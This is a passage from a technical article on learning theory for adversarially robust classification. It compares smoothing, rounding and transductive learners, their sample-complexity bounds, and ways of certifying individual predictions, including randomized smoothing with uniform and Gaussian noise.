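The last part of the proof relies on ĥ having no training errors, so that it minimizes both the loss on V and the loss on C. When every hypothesis makes some errors, the two losses can have different minimizers. Suppose h₁ is wrong on all of V(x) for 10% of the training examples, while h₂ is wrong for 12% of them, each time at a single point of V(x) that belongs to no net. RERM for V returns h₁, whose loss on C is 10%, although h₂ has a loss of 0 on C.

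The standard ERM theorem covers only a hypothesis that minimizes the loss in question. For the agnostic setting, Ashtiani and colleagues therefore run RERM on the sets C(x) and conclude that the learner must know the net. With v = 10, ten dimensions and γ = 0.1, the usual bound on the net's size is about 7 × 10^13 points around every training example.

A small change to the proof removes the requirement. The tolerant goal is to compete with the lowest robust loss on V, and RERM for V is enough for that. Let h* be the best hypothesis in H for V. With ĥ again the output of RERM for V,

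1. the smoothed classifier's loss on U is at most the loss of ĥ on C;
2. the loss of ĥ on C is at most its training loss on C plus ε/2, because the loss class on C has finite VC dimension and training losses are therefore accurate for all hypotheses at once;
3. the training loss of ĥ on C is at most its training loss on V, since C(x) lies inside V(x);
4. the training loss of ĥ on V is at most that of h*, by the definition of RERM;
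5. the training loss of h* on V is at most its true loss plus ε/2, by Hoeffding's inequality, since h* is a single fixed hypothesis.

Together these steps bound the smoothed classifier's loss on U by the lowest loss on V within H, plus ε. The sample size has the same form as in the realizable case, with ε² in place of ε, and the net again appears only in the proof. In the example, RERM returns h₁, whose loss of 10% is exactly what the tolerant goal allows. Ashtiani and colleagues' pseudocode for the agnostic case calls RERM for V, although their text specifies C, and by this argument the pseudocode is correct.

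### How the bounds compare

The table leaves out constants for all three learners, and also logarithmic factors for the last two. For RERM-and-smooth it gives the Euclidean bound.

| Learner | Examples, realizable setting | Agnostic setting | Training requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPaS | (v + log(1/δ))/ε · (1+1/γ)^(ζd) | no guarantee | one call to an ordinary learner |
| Compression scheme | (v·ζd·log(1+1/γ) + log(1/δ))/ε | ε² in place of ε | boosting over a very large list of points |
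| RERM-and-smooth | (v·(log v + d·log(1+1/γ)) + log(1/δ))/ε | ε² in place of ε | one RERM call for V |

Hidden factors make the sample sizes for the compression scheme and RERM-and-smooth very different, although their bounds look almost equal here. The next table gives sufficient sample sizes for v = 10, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01 in the realizable setting. For TPaS and RERM-and-smooth, it uses the classical bound that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis without training errors has a loss of at most (2/m)·(log₂ N + log₂(2/δ)), where N is the number of ways the class can label 2m points. For RERM-and-smooth, N is instead the number of patterns of robust losses on the net. The figures for TPaS are about half of those in the previous section because this bound has smaller constants. For the compression scheme, the table uses the compression bound with 490 examples per hypothesis,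 the number that the classical bound gives for an error of 1/3.

| Setting | TPaS with ERM | Compression scheme | RERM-and-smooth |
|---|---|---|---|
| d = 10, γ = 1 | 30 million | 87 million | 13,500 |
| d = 10, γ = 0.1 | 1.6 × 10^15 | 150 million | 24,000 |
| d = 100, γ = 0.1 | 6 × 10^109 | 960 million | 150,000 |

Learning without an adversary needs 4,900 examples by the same classical bound. RERM-and-smooth needs less than three times as many in ten dimensions with γ = 1.

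In that setting the compression scheme has a worse guarantee than TPaS, despite its linear growth. It runs 486 rounds with 490 examples each, so the final classifier depends on about 238,000 examples. The bound multiplies this number by ln m and divides it by ε. With γ = 1, the compression scheme has the better guarantee only in twelve or more dimensions. A tighter analysis could lower its figures considerably, since they come from the proof and not from what the scheme would need on real data.

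RERM-and-smooth needs few examples, but its computation is harder. TPaS can use any ordinary learner, while RERM has to find a hypothesis that is right at every point of every V(xᵢ), or as close to that as H permits. For linear classifiers and Euclidean balls in the realizable setting, this means finding a boundary at least (1+γ)r away from every example, which is a standard convex problem. For neural networks there is no known efficient method, and adversarial training only approximates RERM. The theorem doesn't cover approximate solutions that leave errors in the training balls, as adversarial training may.

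Bhattacharjee and colleagues had already obtained a bound linear in d with a tolerant variant of RERM. Their bound is Õ(v·d·log(D/(γδ))/ε²), where D is the largest diameter of a perturbation set, but it holds only under additional geometric conditions. RERM-and-smooth needs no such conditions on H.

The remaining factor of d comes from comparing the smoothing ball with all of V(x), which is (1+1/γ)^d times as large. If the ball were compared with U(x) alone, the ratio would be (1/γ)^d, which equals 1 when γ = 1. Ashtiani and colleagues therefore asked in 2025 whether a learner could avoid the dependence on d in that case. In 2026, Montasser removed the dependence in the realizable setting for every γ, including zero, by taking a majority vote over hypotheses instead of over nearby inputs.

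## Must the output be smoothed, and must it be by a vote?

RERM-and-smooth picks a hypothesis from H and then smooths it, which can take the output outside H. Ashtiani and colleagues proved in 2025 that choosing the hypothesis more carefully cannot replace the smoothing for every class. It can for classes whose hypotheses have no isolated errors. For the other classes, rounding the input to a grid can replace the vote.

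### A class that defeats every proper learner

The proof constructs a class of VC dimension 1 on a line. Place n centres so far apart that their reference balls don't overlap, and let every centre have the true label 0. Assign a different prime number p to each subset Z of the centres. For each subset, the class contains a hypothesis h_Z that outputs 1 at the points

x + r/p, x + r/p², x + r/p³, ...

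for every centre x in Z, and 0 everywhere else. The hypothesis with the prime 2, for example, is wrong at distances r/2, r/4, r/8 and so on from each centre in its subset. The hypothesis with the prime 3 is wrong at r/3, r/9, r/27 and so on.

Powers of different primes are never equal, so at most one hypothesis outputs 1 at any given point. The VC dimension is therefore 1, as in the example with 1,000 balls in the previous section.

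Each sequence converges to its centre, so every ball around a centre in Z contains a point where h_Z is wrong. The robust loss of h_Z is therefore 1 at the centres in Z and 0 at the others for both U and V, so tolerance makes no difference. The first point of each sequence would be enough for one fixed r, but the whole sequence keeps the class just as hard when the adversary can move only a thousandth as far.

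A proper learner fails when the class is restricted to hypotheses whose subset contains exactly half of the centres. Suppose n is 1,000 and the data fall evenly on 500 centres that the learner does not know in advance. The hypothesis that fails only at the other 500 has zero robust loss on V, so the tolerantly realizable assumption holds. After 250 examples, at least 750 centres remain unseen, and at least a third of those carry data. A proper learner must output some h_Z, so it must choose 500 centres at which to fail. It cannot tell which unseen centres carry data, so on average at least a third of its choices do, and its expected robust loss is at least 1/3. The same argument works for larger samples if n is larger. Ashtiani and colleagues place copies of the construction for every n side by side on the line, which gives a single class that cannot be properly learned from any number of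 examples.

A vote removes the problem, as it did in that example. The isolated points have zero total length, so every smoothed hypothesis correctly outputs 0 everywhere.

Proper learners fail here only on a tiny part of each ball, and this holds in general. Raman and colleagues proved that, for any class H of finite VC dimension and any share p > 0, RERM for V returns a hypothesis that, for most examples x, is right on all but a share p of V(x). The fraction of examples where this fails exceeds the lowest robust loss on V within H by at most ε. Their sample bound grows as 1/p², but the η-nets from the previous section reduce this to log(1/p), because a hypothesis that is wrong on a share p of V(x) is wrong at some point of a p-net.

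### Classes without isolated errors

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a geometric condition that makes smoothing unnecessary. They call a class α-regular if, for every hypothesis h in the class and every point x, there is a ball of radius α that contains x and to which h gives the same label throughout. x may lie anywhere in that ball, including on its edge. If h is wrong at one point, it is then wrong on a whole ball of radius α.

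Linear classifiers are α-regular for every α, because every point on either side of a flat boundary lies in a ball of radius α that stays on that side. Classifiers that output 1 inside a disc are α-regular for a single α exactly when the discs in the class have a common minimum radius. The class with the primes fails because its hypotheses output 1 only at isolated points.

The paper shows that a classifier is α/2-regular if its boundary is smooth and has *reach* α. The reach is the largest distance α such that every point within α of the boundary has a unique nearest boundary point. For example, the reach of a circle is its radius, since the centre is equally far from every point on the circle.

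Classifiers whose decision boundaries have corners fail the regularity condition. A disc of radius α inside a rectangle gets no closer than 0.41α to a corner, so no such disc contains the points nearer the corner than that. This rules out the class of rectangles, and also neural networks with the common ReLU activation when the flat pieces of their decision boundary meet at an angle. Regularity covers many textbook classes but few of the networks that people smooth in practice.

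Rectangles are still learnable without smoothing. Bhattacharjee and colleagues extend their result to any class for which robust loss on balls of a fixed radius has bounded VC dimension, and the bound uses that dimension in place of v. A disc lies inside a rectangle exactly when its centre lies inside a smaller rectangle, and it lies outside when its centre is outside a larger rectangle with rounded corners. These shapes are simple, so the dimension is finite for rectangles, but it is infinite for the class with the primes.

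Their learner, TolRERM, works for perturbation sets of any shape. Let τ be the distance by which V(x) extends beyond U(x), which is γr for balls. TolRERM draws a distance s at random, between a small positive minimum and τ, and runs RERM on the sets of points within s of each U(xᵢ). The output is the hypothesis itself, so the learner is proper. For a regular class, its sample bound, which the previous section gave in simplified form, is

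m = O( v·d·log(dD/(εδτ)) / ε² ),

where D is the largest diameter of a perturbation set.

The proof again rests on a finite set of points. Suppose H is regular at scale τ/2, and h is wrong at some point of U(x). Then h is wrong throughout a ball of radius τ/2 that contains this point, and the ball fits inside V(x). If C(x) contains a point of every ball of that radius in V(x), then h is wrong somewhere on C(x). Hence

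robust loss of h on U ≤ robust loss of h on C ≤ robust loss of h on V.

RERM-and-smooth needs the smoothed classifier on the left of this chain. Regularity allows h itself to stand there.

The distance s is random because the lowest training loss could rise sharply at one particular distance, and a random s probably avoids such a jump. This randomness isn't necessary, because Raman and colleagues prove a general lemma called *sandwich uniform convergence*. It applies when a third loss lies between two others for every hypothesis, and training estimates of this third loss are accurate for all hypotheses at once. Minimizing the larger loss on the training data is then enough to control the smaller one. The same reasoning removed the net from the agnostic version of RERM-and-smooth. Here it allows RERM to use the full distance τ, so the size of C(x) no longer depends on ε or δ.

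Raman and colleagues also define a condition on perturbations instead of points in space. A set of perturbations is *r-nice* if, whenever h gives some label after a perturbation in the set, h gives the same label after every perturbation in some ball of radius r that contains that perturbation. For example, the reference set could be rotations of a photograph by up to 30 degrees, and the adversary's set rotations by up to 28 degrees. With a radius of 1 degree, an error at one angle must persist over an interval of 2 degrees. Thirty angles are then enough to cover the reference set, however many pixels the photograph has, and the sample size grows as v·log 30. They show that linear classifiers meet the condition for the usual balls around x.

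Without tolerance, regularity does not guarantee proper learning. For linear classifiers whose boundary passes within a fixed distance of the origin, Bhattacharjee and colleagues construct perturbation sets for which every proper learner fails. Each set is a union of many tiny patches on a sphere. The one good classifier succeeds because its boundary cuts off a patch that belongs to none of the relevant sets, and no finite sample reveals which patch that is. Enlarging every set by a fixed τ closes these narrow gaps, so that classifier's loss is no longer zero and the benchmark rises. TolRERM meets the new benchmark with about d²/ε² examples, up to logarithmic factors. The two research groups thus obtain proper learning under different requirements: a well-behaved class with arbitrary sets, or a well-behaved combination of class and sets.

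### Rounding instead of voting

For classes without such a condition, Ashtiani and colleagues offer an alternative to the vote. Choose a set of points C, such as a grid, so that every point of the space is within γr of some point in C. Let C(x) be the grid points that lie in V(x). Their learner, RERM-and-discretize, has two steps:

1. Run RERM on the training sample with the sets C(xᵢ), and call the result ĥ.
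2. Give each input z the label that ĥ gives to the grid point nearest to z.

Suppose the output is wrong at some z in U(x). Then ĥ is wrong at the grid point c nearest to z. Since z is within r of x and c is within γr of z, c is within (1+γ)r of x by the triangle inequality, so c belongs to C(x). The robust loss of the output on U is therefore at most the robust loss of ĥ on C, which is at most the robust loss of ĥ on V.

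In the example on a line, the data points are at −1.5 with label 1 and at 1.5 with label 0, r is 1 and γ is 0.2. Multiples of 0.4 form a suitable grid. The innermost grid points in the two reference intervals are −0.4 and 0.4, so RERM may return the threshold 0.35. V(1.5) begins at 0.3, so this threshold is wrong on a small part of it, but not at any grid point. Rounding then moves the boundary to 0.2, halfway between the grid points 0 and 0.4. The adversary cannot move the right-hand point below 0.5.

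Rounding also handles the class with the primes. At most one hypothesis is wrong at each grid point, so after rounding, at most k hypotheses can fail on a ball that contains k grid points. There are then at most nk + 1 ways to fail on n such balls, instead of 2ⁿ.

The sample size depends on the largest number k of grid points in any V(x):

m = Õ( (v·log k + log(1/δ)) / ε )

in the tolerantly realizable setting, with ε² in place of ε in the agnostic setting. For Euclidean distance, a grid spacing of 2γr/√d is fine enough. Ashtiani and colleagues bound log k by a multiple of d·(log(1+1/γ) + log d).

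The term log d comes from counting the grid points in a cube around V(x), and comparing volumes removes it. Put a small cube, with sides equal to the grid spacing, around each grid point in V(x). These cubes don't overlap, and they all lie in the ball of radius (1+2γ)r around x. Dividing the volume of this ball by the volume of a cube gives

k ≤ (2.07·(2+1/γ))^d,

so log k grows linearly with d. In ten dimensions with γ = 1, the same comparison with exact volumes gives at most about 15 million grid points. For v = 10, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the classical bound used in the previous section then requires about 15,000 examples, compared with 13,500 for RERM-and-smooth. With γ = 0.1, the figures are 23,000 and 24,000.

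The learner doesn't have to list the grid points, because RERM for V can replace RERM for C, by the sandwich lemma, and rounding each coordinate finds the nearest grid point. For images with intensities from 0 to 255, where distance is the largest change in any pixel, setting r = 8 and γ = 1 makes the final step round every pixel to the nearest multiple of 16. The protection comes from training ĥ to be right on all the rounded images that the adversary could produce. Rounding alone gives no protection, since a small change can still push many pixels to a different multiple.

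At test time, rounding needs one evaluation of ĥ, whereas a vote needs dozens and can go wrong by chance. But rounding is much more sensitive to errors left over from training, because one wrong grid point makes the output wrong throughout the cell around it. In ten dimensions with γ = 1, the vote is safe as long as errors fill less than 1/2,048 of V(x). With rounding, if errors filled only a millionth of V(x), scattered at random, about 15 of 15 million grid points would be wrong, and the adversary would need to reach only one of their cells. Rounding is therefore the better choice if the learner solves RERM exactly, but the vote is better if training is approximate.

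Both methods change ĥ only slightly, because the label they give x is always one that ĥ gives to some point within γr of x. Ashtiani and colleagues call such learners "almost proper".

### Replacing labels with unlabelled inputs

Rounding also supports a learner that needs few labels, provided it has many unlabelled inputs. The number of labels depends on VC_V, a smaller version of the VC dimension. VC_V is the size of the largest set of points that H can label in every possible way while keeping the label constant on each V(x). Suppose all inputs lie in an interval of length 10, and V(x) extends 1 to either side of x. Points with different labels must then be more than 2 apart, so VC_V is at most 5 for any class, even if v is 1,000.

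In the realizable setting, the learner tries every labelling of the n unlabelled inputs. For each one, it runs RERM for V and keeps the hypothesis if it makes no robust errors. By Sauer's lemma, only about n^(VC_V) hypotheses survive, and the labelled examples then serve to choose among them. The final step rounds the input as before. The number of unlabelled inputs is about the number of examples that RERM-and-discretize needs. The number of labels is

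Õ( (VC_V·log n + log(1/δ)) / ε² ).

As written, the algorithm calls RERM 2ⁿ times. Adding the inputs one at a time and discarding a partial labelling as soon as no hypothesis fits it robustly avoids this. Sauer's lemma bounds the number of labellings that remain at each stage, so the number of calls is polynomial in n when VC_V is fixed.

The agnostic version has a weaker guarantee, a robust loss of at most three times the lowest robust loss in H, plus ε. If two hypotheses agree on every input near which both keep their label constant, the learner retains only the one whose label is constant near more inputs. Suppose the learner discards the best hypothesis, which has robust loss L. The discarded hypothesis and its replacement each change labels near at most a fraction L of the inputs, roughly, so they differ on at most a fraction 2L. The replacement's robust loss is then at most 3L. If the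 best loss is 10%, the guarantee is only 30% plus ε, so the method is useful mainly when some hypothesis is nearly perfect. The number of labels this version needs depends on a similar dimension defined with the grid sets C(x), which can be larger than VC_V but never exceeds v.

### A finite cover or a doubling measure?

Montasser, Shetty and Zhivotovskiy (2025), in *Beyond Worst-Case Online Classification*, obtained a tolerant learner for any metric space that finitely many balls of radius γr can cover. It needs neither a doubling condition nor a measure. If N is the smallest number of such balls, their bound in the realizable setting is

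m = O( (v·log(N/v) + log(1/δ)) / ε ),

with no hidden logarithmic factors.

The proof uses online learning, in which examples arrive one at a time and the learner predicts each label before receiving it. The learner rounds every input to the nearest centre in the cover. The class can produce at most (eN/v)^v labellings of the N centres. The learner predicts the majority label among the labellings that fit all previous examples. Every mistake eliminates at least half of them, so the learner makes at most v·log₂(eN/v) mistakes.

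To turn a learner with a limit on its mistakes into a robust learner, we cycle through the training examples. Whenever the current classifier is wrong at some z in U(xᵢ), we give the learner z with the label yᵢ and store the example. The mistake limit bounds how often this can happen, so the process ends with a classifier that makes no robust errors on the sample. The stored examples determine this classifier, so the procedure is a compression scheme. Discarding unused examples doesn't change the result, and this stability removes the usual factor of log m.

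A cover of the whole space exists only if the space is bounded, and N grows with the size of the space. Rounding to a grid avoids this because its bound depends only on the number of grid points in one V(x). For images with 3,072 coordinates, r = 8 and γ = 1, covering the whole space takes 16 values per coordinate, while one V(x) contains at most 3, so the logarithms of the two counts differ by a factor of about 2.5. A doubling condition also gives bounds that don't depend on the size of the space or on r.

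In other respects, having a finite cover is a weaker requirement than having a doubling measure. The rationals between 0 and 1 have a finite cover at every scale but no doubling measure. The same is true of the set of infinite sequences whose nth coordinate lies between −2^(−n) and 2^(−n), with Euclidean distance. Only finitely many coordinates matter at any given scale, so a finite cover exists. But more coordinates matter at smaller scales, and balls there grow faster with their radius, so the space is not doubling.

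At a single radius r, a space that permits one method also permits the other, up to a factor of 2 in the tolerance. Given a cover, assign weight 1 to each of its points and weight 0 to every other point. Each smoothing ball of radius γr contains at least one weighted point, and V(x) contains at most k of them, so the volume ratio ρ is at least 1/k. The stability lemma therefore applies, and the vote is among the cover points in W(z). Montasser and colleagues use the same kind of measure to connect covers with their work on smoothed online learning. Conversely, suppose some measure has a positive ρ. Points of U(x) that are more than 2γr apart have disjoint smoothing balls, so there are at most 1/ρ of them, and balls of radius 2γr around them cover U(x). The table compares what each method needs.

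| Learner | Requirement | How it labels an input | Factor multiplying v in the sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| TolRERM | regular class in Euclidean space | by a hypothesis in H | d·log(dD/(εδτ)) |
| RERM-and-smooth | volume ratio ρ > 0 | by a vote over W(x) | log(v/ρ) |
| RERM-and-discretize | at most k cover points in each V(x) | by the label of the nearest cover point | log k |
| Online learner on a cover | N balls cover the space | by a vote over labellings, at the nearest cover point | log(N/v) |

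Montasser and colleagues also proved that the factor log(N/v) is unavoidable in agnostic online learning for some classes. In d dimensions, log N is proportional to d, so their method cannot remove the dependence on dimension in general.

### Labelling a whole batch at once

The dependence on the dimension does disappear if the learner receives its test inputs in a batch. *Transductive Robust Learning Guarantees* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) studies this *transductive* setting, in which the learner receives n labelled examples and n unlabelled test inputs, and only has to label those test inputs. An adversary may have moved any of the examples and test inputs by up to r. For balls, the competing hypothesis must be right within 2r of each original input, so the tolerance γ is 1.

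In the realizable setting, the learner picks any hypothesis h in H that

- gives the correct label to everything within r of each training input it received, and
- gives a constant label, whichever it is, to everything within r of each test input it received.

Such a hypothesis exists because the ball of radius r around a moved input lies inside the ball of radius 2r around the original. With probability at least 1 − δ, the fraction of test inputs that h mislabels is at most

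(v·log₂(2n) + log₂(1/δ)) / n.

For v = 10 and δ = 0.01, about 2,600 training examples and as many test inputs are enough for an error of 5%, in any number of dimensions.

The proof relies on h giving the original test input x and the moved input z the same label, which it does because x lies within r of z. Any mistake on z is therefore also a mistake on x, so only the 2n original inputs matter. The class can label these in about (2n)^v ways. For any one labelling with s mistakes, the chance that a random split puts all s mistakes among the test inputs is at most 2^(−s). Adding up these chances over all labellings gives the bound. The learner doesn't need a net or a grid, because it can require h to be constant around the points it has to label.

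This learner is proper, but it doesn't contradict the impossibility result. In the class with the primes, the test inputs show which additional centres carry data, so the learner can pick a hypothesis that fails elsewhere. A new batch may require a different hypothesis. The agnostic guarantee is weaker than the tolerant goal because it allows about twice the lowest robust loss at radius 2r.

One can ordinarily turn a transductive learner into an inductive one, which must label inputs that arrive later, by mixing each new input with held-out training inputs and labelling them all as a batch. The new input is no more likely to be mislabelled than the others. Montasser and colleagues explain why this fails against an adversary. An error rate of 5% on a batch of 1,000 allows 50 mistakes, and the adversary may be able to choose which inputs are mislabelled, including the one that matters.

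The transductive result led Ashtiani and colleagues to ask whether their techniques could also remove the dependence on d in the inductive setting when γ = 1, where a single smoothing ball covers all of U(x). But that ball is centred at x, and the learner receives only z. With a grid of cubes of side 2r, for example, the adversary can usually move x into any of 2^d cubes, and the output must be correct in all of them.

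For RERM-and-smooth, the dependence on d is unavoidable if RERM may return any hypothesis with the fewest robust training errors. Two balls of radius r whose centres are at least r apart share at most 0.866^d of their volume, and U(x) can hold exponentially many such centres. V(x) can therefore hold exponentially many disjoint error regions, each large enough to decide a vote. As in the construction with the primes, there are n balls, and each subset of them has its own hypothesis and its own region in every ball. The hypothesis is wrong on its regions in the balls of its subset. The class still has VC dimension 1, and in high dimensions there are enough regions for n to be about 0.2d. After 0.1d examples, at least half of the balls remain unseen. RERM may return the hypothesis that is wrong in every unseen ball, and smoothing does not remove its errors.

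## How is the label of one test point certified?

The learners in the previous sections produce a smoothed classifier that is correct throughout U(x) for most examples x, but their guarantees don't identify those examples. The stability lemma provides a test for a single input. Its premise depends only on the share of V(x) that the base classifier h mislabels, which random sampling can bound.

### Sampling the reference ball

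The user fixes r, γ and a failure probability α, and then proceeds as follows:

1. Run h on a few random points of W(x) and take the majority label as the candidate.
2. Draw n new random points from V(x) and count how many of them h labels differently from the candidate.
3. Compute an upper confidence bound, at level 1 − α, on the share of V(x) that h labels differently.
4. If the bound is below ρ/2, certify the candidate for all of U(x). Otherwise abstain.

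This procedure follows directly from the lemma. A certificate can be false only if the true share is at least ρ/2 and the confidence bound misses it, which happens with probability at most α. The points in step 2 must be new because a candidate chosen to fit a sample looks better on that sample than it really is.

The calculation is simplest when all n points agree with the candidate. If h disagreed on a share e of V(x), the chance of seeing no disagreement among the n points would be (1 − e)^n. The user can therefore certify the label once (1 − ρ/2)^n is below α, which takes about 2·ln(1/α)/ρ points. The table gives the number of points for α = 0.001.

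| Setting | Disagreement must fill less than | Points needed if all agree |
|---|---|---|
| d = 2, γ = 1 | 1/8 of V(x) | 52 |
| d = 2, γ = 0.1 | 1/242 | 1,669 |
| d = 10, γ = 1 | 1/2,048 | about 14,000 |
| d = 10, γ = 0.1 | about 2 in 10^11 | about 4 × 10^11 |

A certificate is still possible when a few sampled points disagree, but it needs a larger sample. In the plane with γ = 1, a sample of 200 points can include up to 11 disagreements, and a sample of 1,000 can include about 90. If h disagrees on 12% of V(x), the lemma still applies, but the user needs a very large sample to show that the disagreement rate is below 12.5%.

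The failure probability α applies to one attempt. A user has to divide α among the attempts if they repeat the test on the same input until it succeeds, or if they try twenty radii and report the largest that passes.

The sample comes from V(x), while the vote runs over W(x). The method of Ettedgui and colleagues, described earlier, separates the two in the same way. They define a certificate as any lower bound on the winning label's share of the vote at the worst point an adversary can reach. Under this definition, a disagreement share of e on V(x) gives the certificate 1 − e/ρ. They also prove that sampling from a fine enough grid of small cubes brings the bound as close as desired to the true worst case. The number of cubes their proof requires grows exponentially with the dimension.

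### Predicting with a sampled vote

The certificate applies to the exact majority vote over W(z), but a deployed classifier takes the majority vote of h at n random points of W(z). If h is wrong on at most a third of W(z), Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance of a wrong majority by e^(−n/18), so 125 points are enough to keep it below 0.001.

To guarantee this two-to-one margin, the certificate must use the stricter limit ρ/3. It then requires 80 agreeing points instead of 52 in the plane with γ = 1, and about 21,000 instead of about 14,000 in ten dimensions.

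Even then, the exact vote is correct at every point of U(x), while the sampled vote is only probably correct at each point. An adversary who submits 1,000 points, each with a new random draw, may have a 63% chance of getting at least one wrong answer. A small sample is enough to guard against a known number of attempts. With 374 points per vote, the chance of any error in a million attempts is at most 0.001. In 2023, Ashtiani and colleagues likewise noted that a larger sample can cover a larger set of test points. But no fixed sample size protects against unlimited attempts.

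### Region-based classification

Researchers used sampled votes as a defence before they had certificates for them. In *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification*, Cao and Gong (2017) began with a handwritten 0 and nine adversarial versions of it, each of which a neural network classified as a different digit. They drew 10,000 random points from a small hypercube around each adversarial image. The network labelled most of these points 0, so the attack had moved the image only just across the decision boundary.

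Their classifier therefore returns the majority label among random points in a hypercube around the input. They trained the network in the usual way, without noise. They set the hypercube's side to the largest length that did not reduce accuracy on a validation set of unaltered images. A larger hypercube forces the attacker to move farther past the boundary, but one that is too large includes points from other classes.

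Carlini and Wagner's targeted attacks, the strongest at the time, always succeeded against the undefended network, but against the vote they succeeded less than 20% of the time on MNIST and less than 7% on CIFAR-10. Cao and Gong also tested an attacker who knows about the vote and pushes the image farther past the boundary. When this attacker doubled the perturbation, the success rate on MNIST reached as much as 64%.

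These results were measured against particular attacks. Cohen and colleagues classify the method as a heuristic defence, without a proved guarantee. A different attack might do better, such as one that searches directly for a point where the vote fails.

### The overlap certificate

A guarantee for this kind of vote comes from comparing the smoothing sets of two points, the test point x and the point z to which the adversary moves it. The smoothing set W(x) is the ball of radius s around x, over which the vote runs. Let p be the share of W(x) that has the winning label, and let o be the share of W(x) that also lies in W(z).

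Two things can reduce the winning label's share. The move removes a share 1 − o of the old ball from the vote, and in the worst case h gave the winning label to all of it. The move also adds new points, and in the worst case h gives all of them the other label. The winning label therefore keeps a share of at least

p − (1 − o)

of the vote at z. This exceeds one half if o > 3/2 − p.

On a line, if z is a distance δ from x, then o = 1 − δ/(2s), which gives the radius s(2p − 1) mentioned earlier. With p = 0.9, the radius is 0.8s. In the plane, the same p requires the discs to share more than 60% of their area, which limits the distance to 0.64s.

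When the two balls are disjoint, o is 0 and the bound is p − 1, which is never positive, so the certificate guarantees nothing even if the vote at x is unanimous. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) uses the same worst case to prove upper limits on what uniform noise can certify, and these limits shrink as the dimension grows.

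Sampling V(x) avoids the problem because it examines the points that the vote at z will use. In the plane with γ = 0.1, an adversary can move x by ten smoothing radii, much farther than is needed to separate the discs. According to the table above, 1,669 agreeing points are enough to certify the label against a move of ten radii.

### The Gaussian certificate

Cohen and colleagues' certificate also depends only on the vote at x, but Gaussian noise is unbounded, so the certified radius has no fixed maximum. Let the noise have standard deviation σ in every coordinate, and let p be the probability that h gives the winning label to a noisy copy of x.

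Suppose the adversary moves x by a distance δ. The certificate has to hold for every base classifier that has the value p at x, so the task is to find the one that loses the most votes in the move. Let t be a point's displacement from x, measured along the direction of the adversary's move. The ratio of the point's probability density under the new noise to its density under the old noise is

exp( (tδ − δ²/2) / σ² ).

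This ratio depends only on t and increases with it. The worst classifier therefore gives the winning label to the points with the smallest t, which become rarer after the move, and the other label to the rest. Its boundary is flat and perpendicular to the move. Any other classifier with the same p gives the winning label to some points with a higher ratio instead, so it keeps at least as many votes. This is the reasoning behind the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistical testing.

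Only one coordinate now matters. Before the move, t is normal with mean 0, so the boundary must lie at t = σ·Φ⁻¹(p) for the winning label to have probability p. Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. After the move, the mean of t is δ, and the winning label's probability is

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − δ/σ ).

If an adversary moves x by a distance δ, the winning label is guaranteed more than half the vote exactly when δ < σ·Φ⁻¹(p), so the certified ℓ2 radius is σ·Φ⁻¹(p). For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is about 0.5 × 2.33, or 1.16. If the adversary moves x by 1, the winning label still has at least about 63% of the vote.

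No larger radius can be certified from p alone, because the classifier with the flat boundary has the same p and its smoothed label changes just beyond this radius.

### What the Gaussian procedure costs

The procedure for a real network estimates p in two stages. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to choose the candidate label and 100,000 more to compute a lower confidence bound on p. At α = 0.001, this took 110 seconds per ImageNet image on their hardware. A prediction without a certificate needs far fewer copies, and took 0.15 seconds with 100.

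The number of copies limits the radius that can be certified. If all n copies receive the same label, the lower bound on p is α^(1/n), which for 100,000 copies gives a radius of 3.81σ. With that many copies, even a classifier that outputs the same label everywhere can't be certified for a larger radius. Certifying 4σ takes about 220,000 copies, and 5σ takes about 24 million.

A larger σ allows larger certified radii but obscures the image more. With σ = 0.5, the smoothed ImageNet classifier was correct on 57% of unaltered images, and its certified accuracy was 37% at radius 1. With σ = 1, these figures fell to 44% and 33%, but certified accuracy was still 12% at radius 3, where the classifier with σ = 0.5 cannot certify any image.

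Cohen and colleagues estimate the vote by sampling, so their prediction procedure abstains when no label leads clearly. An adversary who stays inside the certified radius may still reach a point where the vote is nearly tied, and the procedure will then usually abstain. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the winning label keeps a margin. For a two-to-one margin, the formula above gives σ·(Φ⁻¹(p) − 0.43), which reduces the radius in the example from 1.16 to 0.95.

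Each image's certificate has some probability of being wrong, so certifying a whole test set produces some false certificates. Cohen and colleagues measured a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5 on 500 ImageNet images. They derive a formula that corrects for the false certificates, and it gives a true certified accuracy of at least 48% on those images with probability 99%.

None of this covers images outside the test set. Jin, Yi and Huang (2025), in *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier*, say research on certified robustness across the whole input distribution is still scarce. They prove a bound that applies across that distribution for a classifier that votes over random changes to both the input and the network's weights.

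### Which certificate reaches farther?

The next table compares the three certificates in their best case, where h gives the same label to every sampled point. Each certificate uses 100,000 points and α = 0.001, and the radii are in units of the smoothing radius s. The Gaussian noise has the same root-mean-square length as uniform noise on the smoothing ball.

| Dimension | Sampling V(x) | Overlap | Gaussian |
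|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84 | 0.81 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.41 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.38 |

Sampling V(x) reaches farthest in low dimensions, but in a hundred dimensions it is the weakest of the three.

The shape of h's errors also matters. Cohen and colleagues construct a base classifier on a line for which the Gaussian method certifies far too small a radius. In one version, h outputs 0 between −0.61 and 0.61 and 1 everywhere else, and σ is 1. At x = 0, label 1 wins with only 54% of the vote, so the certified radius is 0.1. But label 1's share of the vote is smallest at 0, so the smoothed label is 1 on the whole line.

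A uniform window with the same standard deviation reaches 1.73 to either side. The region with label 0 is 1.23 long, which is less than half of any such window, so the premise of the lemma holds for every r. For r = 10, h outputs 0 on 5.2% of V(0), which is below the limit of 7.4%. A sample of 5,000 points would almost always be enough to certify the label.

The Gaussian certificate is better than the one from sampling V(x) when the boundary of h is flat. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in this case, the Gaussian certificate computed with the exact value of p equals the true distance from x to the boundary for any σ. Sampling V(x) cannot certify that full distance, because V(x) extends beyond U(x) and crosses the boundary first. In the plane, with the boundary at distance 1 and a smoothing radius of 0.2, the lemma limits r to 0.90.

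### Auditing a black box

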